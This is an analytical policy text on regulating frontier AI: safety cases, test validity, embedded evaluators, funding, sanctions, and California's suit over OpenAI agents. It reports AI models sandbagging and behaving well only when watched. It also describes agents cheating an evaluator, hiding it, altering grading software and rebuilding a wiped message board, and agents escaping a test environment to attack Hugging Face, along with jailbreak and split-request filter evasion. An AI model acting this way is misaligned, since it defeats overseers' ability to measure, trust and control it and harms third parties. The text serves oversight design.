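Under a numerical bar, the regulator chooses the test, whereas a safety case requires the developer to make a specific claim about its system and defend it. The developer sets out the evidence, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions it has made. In the most ambitious version, the developer argues that the chance of its system causing a catastrophe stays below a set level for a stated period. So far, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases only for particular risks.

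Suppose Halden wants to sell access to the model that gave 61 dangerous answers when tested without its refusals. Halden cannot argue that the model lacks the ability, so it argues that a filter will stop people from using that ability. The figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | During six months as a paid service, the model will not give novices usable help with a dangerous pathogen |
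| Evidence | Testers tried 3,000 times to get past the filter and never succeeded |
| Assumption | Attackers will behave like the testers, who each used one account for two weeks |
| Rebuttal | Attackers can work for months and divide a request among many accounts. Even if they behave like the testers, the results are consistent with a success rate of 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 attempts, that would mean about 20 successes |

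A good reviewer looks for facts that would make each step fail. The testers may have used an older version of the model or been less skilled than a real attacker. The claim may be too narrow, like Halden's, which covers novices but not trained biologists. The reviewer should also test the filter independently, because a developer chooses what goes into its own case and may not have thought of the strongest attack.

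Halden could respond by linking accounts that share a payment card, repeating the test with divided requests, and shortening the period to one month. The office might then approve a trial for vetted customers but still refuse a public service. The exchange gives both sides a record of what they relied on. If an attacker later succeeds with divided requests, the office knows which part of the case was wrong and which other approvals depend on the same assumption.

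Reviewers have good reason to scrutinize claims about safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which people found over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but users have recovered it by retraining the model or wording requests cleverly. Filtering the material out before training seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge, though not for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A safety case that relies on the model lacking dangerous knowledge is stronger than one that relies on a filter on its inputs or outputs, provided that testers have tried to restore the knowledge.

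Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose dangers they largely understood. Safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that in such cases a polished document may create a false sense of safety. They describe it as an open problem to determine the conditions under which safety cases suit frontier AI.

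Safety cases are also slow to review. Chinese officials could not have completed 133 filings in two months if each had involved a long argument and an independent attempt to refute it. It would be sensible for regulators to use fixed question sets for ordinary services and require safety cases only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. Those models should have to pass the question sets as well, since a developer that cannot meet a simple test should not be able to win approval with a safety case instead.

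### Harms without known probabilities

Both methods depend on evidence that AI tests often cannot provide. Carpenter and Ezell explain part of the problem using an idea from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control.

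An office can still compare its options without choosing a single probability. In the earlier example of a veto, a safe release had a value to society of 1 and an unsafe one a value of −30. Suppose one expert thinks Halden's model is 85 per cent likely to be safe, another says 99 per cent, and no data can show who is right. The office could also allow a trial with fifty customers, which would have a value of 0.1 if the model is safe and only −0.5 if it is not, because officials could stop the trial early.

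| Option | Value to society if 85% likely to be safe | Value to society if 99% likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −3.65 | +0.69 |
| Trial with fifty customers | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The trial is slightly better than refusal whichever expert is right, while a full release could be a disaster. Choosing the trial resembles robust decision making, in which planners for climate and disaster risks look for a choice that works tolerably across many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI. The trial's advantage also depends on the office's ability to stop it in time. If the loss from an unsafe trial were 0.6 instead of 0.5, refusal would be better under the more pessimistic estimate.

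Harm that nobody has put on the list is a harder problem. Much safety testing is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The testers look for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

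Imagined disasters can also make officials too cautious. Someone can always describe a route from a new model to the end of the world, so an office that refused every model with such a story would never approve anything. Carpenter and Ezell argue that officials should also consider how people would respond as a disaster unfolded. That seems right for a slow or local failure, but it is less reassuring for a released pathogen, which could spread before anyone understood its source.

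### What a test result leaves out

Even when testers have thought of a danger, a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in how testers word a question or set up the software can also alter the score. An office should therefore ask for the best result a skilled team could get, and how much effort it took. If the score was still rising when the team ran out of time, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

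The evidence is even weaker for predicting real harm, because laboratory tasks have clear goals and end quickly, while real work is often vague and involves other people and AI systems. Officials would learn more from trials with many human participants, but these are slow and expensive, and in fields such as biological weapons they may create new risks.

Some harms also build up over many separate conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of exchanges in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. Testing one answer at a time could miss such a pattern. The office needs evidence from actual use to assess this kind of harm, which is another reason to approve in stages and make monitoring a condition of approval.

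Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Training rewards behaviour that evaluators approve of, and Carpenter and Ezell cite concerns that an advanced model could learn to behave well only when observed. It could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework treats sandbagging as a behaviour to watch for. The studies behind the concerns Carpenter and Ezell cite date from 2023 and 2024 and do not show how often current models behave this way outside experiments.

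In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents under evaluation cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and altered the software that graded them. This is more direct than behaving well to pass a test, but it damages the evidence in the same way, because the score no longer measures what the office thinks it measures. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

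Repeating the same test does not solve this, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it every time. The office should look for evidence that fails in different ways:

- Testers can run grading software on machines that the model cannot reach, and compare its scores with a sample that people grade by hand.
- Developers can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, where the model has fewer clues that anyone is checking.
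- Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. Carpenter and Ezell regard such methods as promising, but in 2024 it was still uncertain how much they could reveal about large models.

None of these would prove that a model behaves well when nobody is watching. But if their results conflict with the main test, the office has a clear reason not to approve. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it must explain the conflict before proceeding.

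Ziosi and colleagues class the validity of capability tests as a problem on which scientists have not reached a consensus. They class the inconsistent use of thresholds as a problem where people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it. An office could fix inconsistent thresholds with a common rule, but a rule cannot make an unreliable test reliable. The office should therefore set a date for reviewing each test rather than write today's tests into permanent law.

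### Time to build and time to check

Developers may start on the next model before these checks are finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish two numbers for each new generation of model. The first, time to build, would run from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, would be how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined beforehand. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

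They call the second number "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because a review can have an agreed end, whereas understanding may not. Each laboratory would also publish a rule for what it must finish before its next important step, such as certain evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. If the two clocks show that checking is falling behind, the rule would determine whether work has to pause.

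Suppose Halden builds a model every 60 days and starts the next one immediately, while its only review team needs 90 days for each. The second model is ready on day 120, but the review of the first ends on day 150. Any flaw reviewers find in that last month may already be in the second model. When the third model is ready, the review of the second still has 60 days left, and the delay grows by 30 days with each generation. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unresolved findings "review debt". If a rule barred Halden from using a new model until reviewers had finished with the previous one, the company would have to wait, hire a second team or make its models easier to check.

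Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the gap between the clocks as a warning sign and see no reason why a review must be shorter than training. The ratio does not measure safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. They cite the two months that OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic as an example of a delay worth recording, but not as evidence for any particular ratio.

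They also expect laboratories to manipulate both numbers once the numbers matter. A laboratory could start the building clock late, or define the review too narrowly to include the hardest questions. They therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep the clocks and the raw records, and publish any change to its counting method. Until such a supervisor exists, each laboratory would keep its own clocks and disclose that it does. Fixing the rule in advance still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to decide what counts as a finished review.

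Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose an interest, since three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they do not claim that theory proves their measures would work. Their proposal is easy to start because a laboratory can publish the numbers without anyone's permission. A binding pause is much harder to adopt alone, because a company that stopped while its rivals continued could lose its lead without making the world safer. Under the proposal, the pause would take effect only once enough laboratories had agreed to it. An approval office could apply the same completion rule to every developer in its jurisdiction from the start, although that would not slow developers abroad.

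## Choosing who examines and who decides

Somebody has to keep the two clocks, read Halden's safety case and, if necessary, refuse approval. One body can do all of this, as the FDA does for medicines, or several can share the work. Examining a model takes technical skill and access to the model, while deciding takes legal authority and the willingness to use it against a company that may have spent billions of dollars. Few candidates have all of these, so a workable design may need to split the two jobs.

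The table gives a rough judgement of six candidates.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Has to compete with developers for staff | Good towards developers if its funding is secure; weaker towards politicians | Months, or longer if understaffed | Yes, if legislators grant it |
| Testing institute without powers | Can be high | Needs the government's money and the developers' cooperation | Weeks, once a developer shares the model | None |
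| Licensed private verifiers | High, because they can pay well | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Fast, because slow firms lose customers | Only if the law makes a pass compulsory |
| Evaluators inside the company | High, and they see the most | Depends on their contract | Fastest, because they can watch training | None so far |
| Company board with outside duties | Relies on what managers report | Weak | Immediate | Yes, over its own company |
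| International body | Would borrow national experts | Good towards any one company; limited by its member states | Slowest | Only through its members |

A board can already order its company to wait, and legislators could give directors a duty to the public as well as to shareholders. But OpenAI's history suggests that this power is fragile. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days because investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board is more useful for hearing complaints from outside examiners than for giving approval.

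### Who pays, appoints, dismisses and controls access

Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, can result from ordinary pressures, even without bribery. An evaluator might soften a finding to get a contract renewed, or an official who hopes to work for a developer might avoid a dispute with it. The strength of these pressures depends on who pays the examiners, who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and who controls what they see.

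Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron, the American energy company, paid millions to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which signed the accounts. Both firms collapsed. NASA takes more care with software that could endanger astronauts. A separate team with its own managers and budget checks it, because any one of these protections alone could fail.

A tester's access to the model matters as much as who pays the tester. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model and weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with access to the model's weights counts as 1, and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. If testers paid by the developer had an independence weight of 0.5 (an invented figure), 1,000 of their hours through the public interface would count as 100, the same as 100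 hours by fully independent testers with the model's weights. Mehta's figures for access are placeholders, but weighting by access discourages developers from advertising a huge number of hours in which testers saw very little.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on the findings. They also want developers to give evaluators the access that senior staff have for comparable work, and to let them speak directly to the board. Finally, they want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

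### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervision meets most of these conditions. Examiners work inside large banks, but the state pays them from its own budget or from a levy on the banks, and a bank cannot dismiss them for asking difficult questions.

The examiners also have escalating powers, which according to Rosenbacke and colleagues run from asking questions to issuing warnings to giving orders. The supervisor's stronger powers include freezing a product, blocking a dividend and making the bank raise more capital, and its strongest is withdrawing the licence. Supervisors use the milder powers far more often, but a warning has little effect on a bank that doubts an order will follow.

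An AI office could escalate in the same way. Suppose an examiner at Halden finds that an internal model has accessed a network without permission. The examiner asks for an explanation within two days. If the answer is poor, the office sends Halden's board a written warning, then orders the company to disconnect the model, and finally suspends its permission to train a successor. Because Halden knows this sequence beforehand, it has good reason to answer the first question properly.

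Supervisors with strong powers can still hesitate to use them. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023, and FINMA later said that its powers needed strengthening. An AI office might also hesitate if its only serious option were to shut down a developer that the government relied on. It would need intermediate powers, such as limiting which company systems a model may use.

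Supervision can begin without a statute. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house. If it heard rumours about a member, the clearing house inspected that bank and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that AI developers could start with a contract. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Banks needed the clearing house to settle payments, so expulsion hurt them, and one bank's failure could start a run on the others. AI developers have no association that they need as much.

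### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

American aviation offers the opposite lesson. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Under FAA oversight, Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

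The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development but had not updated key certification documents to match. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if they had known the details.

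The US House transportation committee published its own investigation in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf.

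The FAA could not have done all the work itself, and neither could an AI office. The office can let developers run routine tests, such as fixed sets of forbidden questions. But its own staff should examine any feature that is new or could cause a catastrophe, and the developer should have to tell them when such a feature changes. A developer's employee who tests on the office's behalf also needs to be able to report directly to the office, not through a manager with a release date to meet.

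### Evaluators inside AI companies

With bank examiners in mind, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

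Anthropic moved first, publishing *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September. It and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October, when a team from METR received its access. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

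The terms differ a good deal. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own.

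| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six researchers, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
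| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and desks. But OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

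Critics focused on the limits of OpenAI's assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal company messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot discuss a concern in any detail without the company's knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

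Even when an examiner has generous access, the public may have little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. That is an improvement over an ordinary company report, but an approving office would need the unredacted version. In Transluce's case, that version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

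In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is fair, but a strict rule against these ties would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Accenture has a different conflict of interest, because it helps businesses adopt AI and so gains when they trust the technology. Using several evaluators and publishing their disagreements would reduce the problem but not solve it.

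The more basic objection is that none of these evaluators can stop a developer from going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's plan with bank supervision and find that it places evaluators inside the company but doesn't give them independent pay, a supervisory ladder or the power to act. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, shares some of this concern. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Publication does have some effect. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic has added to calls for new regulation, although legislation takes far longer than a training run.

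Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor. Developers would pay into a common fund that an independent body runs, so that no laboratory pays its own examiners. The supervisor could block training above a stated level of computing, release above a stated level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a closed test environment. A contract could establish all this without a new law. But it could fail without attracting notice if the company negotiated exceptions for everything important or wrote triggers that no model would ever meet. The company could also dismiss the supervisor if it kept the right to end the contract.

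The developers' position has moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. Such a law could keep the evaluators in place even if the company wanted them to leave. They could also stop a project only if a further clause gave them that power.

### Private verifiers under licence

A government short of experts could license private firms to check AI projects. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed such "regulatory markets" in 2023. In Mehta's summary, the government sets the outcomes it wants, then licenses and audits private regulators, which compete to oversee developers. These regulators could pay higher salaries than a ministry can and try new tests without waiting for a legislature.

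Competition may also reward leniency. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 9 per cent chance of passing the good test twice. If Halden could take such a model to five verifiers in turn and show the office only an approval, the chance would rise to about 38 per cent, assuming the verifiers made their mistakes independently. This would happen even if every verifier were honest, and the chance would be higher still if some relaxed their tests to win customers. The office should therefore assign the verifier itself, pay it from a common fund, and see every result, including those from verifiers the developer dropped.

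California's scheme for approved verifiers is voluntary. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor. But the developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, so nobody would make a binding decision based on the audit.

### The American testing centre

The same draft would put the US government's own testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now CAISSI. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological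 or chemical weapons. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An office that approved models would be better off without that duty, because foreign regulators could cite its refusals to justify their own restrictions.

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, allowed the centre to test major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later made agreements too. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation. Transformer credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. The centre was only marginally involved in the administration's decisions on particular models in 2026.

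The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent agency now fills in. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. However, the centre's web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

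Control has since moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

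A testing body can be close to a head of government and still do useful work. Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Yet Transformer found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and the results are secret. If a finding changed on its way to the president, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. A director with a fixed term, a published reporting line and a duty to publish each assessment would make interference easier to see.

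### What an adequate body would cost

Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million. One bill in Congress would raise the American figure to $20 million, the most a procedural rule allows, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million.

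The most detailed cost estimate is in the Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which uses mid-2025 figures. The memo proposes an expanded centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Some tests need the model's weights, and to hold them safely the centre would have to build a computing facility that could resist theft by a foreign state. The facility could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 specialised chips.

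These figures total between $490 million and $1.05 billion over five years. The industry could probably afford that, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over the same period. But the sum is probably too low for an approval office. The memo describes a body that tests models and warns the president, and leaves legal powers such as subpoenas for later study. An office that ruled on applications would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to handle appeals.

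Developers could fund the office through a levy, as banks fund their regulators. The law should fix the amount and make it due whatever the office decides, so that no company can threaten to withhold it. The office would then not have to ask Congress for funds each year, though a levy would not protect it from a hostile president.

### An international approver

A national regulator cannot block a model that a company trains and uses abroad. In 2023 Robert Trager and other governance researchers proposed an International AI Organization to deal with this. It would certify countries rather than models, by checking whether each country's regulator met common standards. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. National regulators would still examine the models, so developers would not have to share their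 secrets with an international body.

Banking is similar, though without the trade penalties. Supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree common standards through the Basel Committee, and each applies them at home. Mehta suggests the same pattern for AI, in which the American, British and European bodies would use a common reporting format and recognise one another's work.

A single body that approved every frontier model would be harder to create, because the United States and China would each have to let foreigners delay their leading companies. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. But a training run is harder to check than a count of missiles, because it looks much like any other work in a data centre. Amodei makes global coordination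 the last of three steps and stresses that compliance would be hard to verify.

Mutual recognition would be easier to arrange, but it brings back the problem of the lenient verifier. If approval in one country were valid in all, developers would apply wherever the tests were weakest. Countries could instead share test results and still decide for themselves, though some work would be repeated. A developer would then have to disclose every earlier application, so a refusal in London would be on file when the company applied in Washington.

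## Enforcing decisions and letting them be challenged

Refusing to approve a model achieves little if its developer can release it anyway and pay a fine too small to matter. An approving office needs sanctions strong enough to deter developers, and a way to find projects whose developers never applied for approval. It also needs limits on its own power, because an official who can stop a company's main product without giving reasons may do so by mistake or under political pressure.

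### A ladder of sanctions

The best-known theory of how regulators should use sanctions comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. It presents enforcement as a pyramid, with steps much like a bank supervisor's. The regulator starts at the bottom with questions and persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, orders and fines to withdrawal of the licence, and it moves back down once the company fixes the problem. Most cases should end near the bottom, where enforcement takes fewer resources and the company still has reason to share information. But persuasion works only if the company believes the regulator is able and willing to withdraw the licence.

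Suppose an examiner asks Halden to make a $2 million repair to its monitoring of internal agents. Halden's revenue is $800 million, so the largest fine under EU law would be 3 per cent of that, or $24 million. If only money counts, Halden should make the repair if it thinks the chance of paying the full fine is above 1 in 12. If the largest fine were $1 million, Halden would save money by ignoring the examiner even if it were certain to be fined. A large fine also won't deter Halden if nobody expects the regulator to impose it.

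Credit Suisse had little reason to expect the strongest sanction. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, reviewed its own conduct in December 2023, nine months after the bank's collapse. It counted 108 on-site inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them about high or critical risks. FINMA had reprimanded the bank nine times and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against it. The scandals and losses continued until customers withdrew their money and the government arranged a takeover by UBS.

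FINMA could have withdrawn the bank's licence, but doing that to such a large bank might have started the crisis it wanted to prevent. It also had no power to impose fines, which would have given it a penalty between milder measures and withdrawing the licence. FINMA later asked for that power and for rules that would hold named senior managers responsible. But missing powers explain only part of the failure. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

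An AI office could more readily use the threat of suspension if it could suspend one model, or the training of its successor, while the developer's existing services continued. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is only a claim. The office could therefore rehearse by ordering each developer to halt a training run for an hour once a year, sending examiners to watch, and publishing how long the halt took.

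Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may need to go straight to the upper steps of the ladder instead of climbing one step at a time. If Halden's agents are attacking another company's computers, the office should first order Halden to disconnect the agents, then ask for an explanation.

### The powers in force in late 2026

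Of the three sets of rules for frontier developers, only the EU's gives officials a full range of escalating enforcement powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing to let it test a model.

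| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General, through the courts | A financial services office and the Attorney General |
| Power over the model | Restrict, withdraw or recall it | None comparable | None comparable, but developers need a current disclosure statement to operate |
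| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Commission began with its mildest enforcement measure, requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August. On 11 September, when a journalist asked what the Commission could do about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. A month later, Euronews presented the incidents as the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

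The Commission's reported steps so far are questions and warnings, not fines or withdrawals. Staffing may limit how quickly it can go further. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Morrison Foerster reports that amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement pays $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki. The new office can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's own.

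### What the largest fine would cost

OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue has probably grown since, so $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, is a cautious figure for a leading developer. The table compares OpenAI with a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York.

| Penalty | Amount for the leading developer | Time it takes to earn that | Time for a company with $500 million in revenue |
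|---|---|---|---|
| Largest EU fine | $600 million | 11 days | About 13 days (on a fine of €15 million, which is more than 3% of its revenue) |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | 2.2 days |
| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| New York, a full year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 | 10 minutes | 6.4 hours |

Suppose that the leading developer could raise one month's revenue by 10 per cent, about $167 million, by releasing a model before it had finished its tests. A $3 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay it. The largest EU fine would deter it only if it thought it had at least a 28 per cent chance of paying in full. The power to withdraw the model is a stronger threat. If that model brought in half the company's revenue, each day off the market would cost about $27 million, and after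 22 days the loss would match the largest fine.

The state fines look less weak if they are meant to make companies disclose documents rather than to punish dangerous conduct. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. A developer may well publish a framework to avoid bad publicity, whatever the size of the fine. But these fines would be far too low to enforce a refusal, because the developer could treat them as a cost of release. A fine for ignoring a refusal should exceed what the developer gains by releasing the model.

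### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 was of little use against OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, because the state had judged the incident below the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore relied on general laws, much as the federal government used an export-control order in the same year. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto the broader SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 had itself lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

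On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger the community at large. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three main allegations:

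- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape, after removing safeguards that its public models have. Hundreds of its agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.
- OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
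- OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. It admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident, and it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

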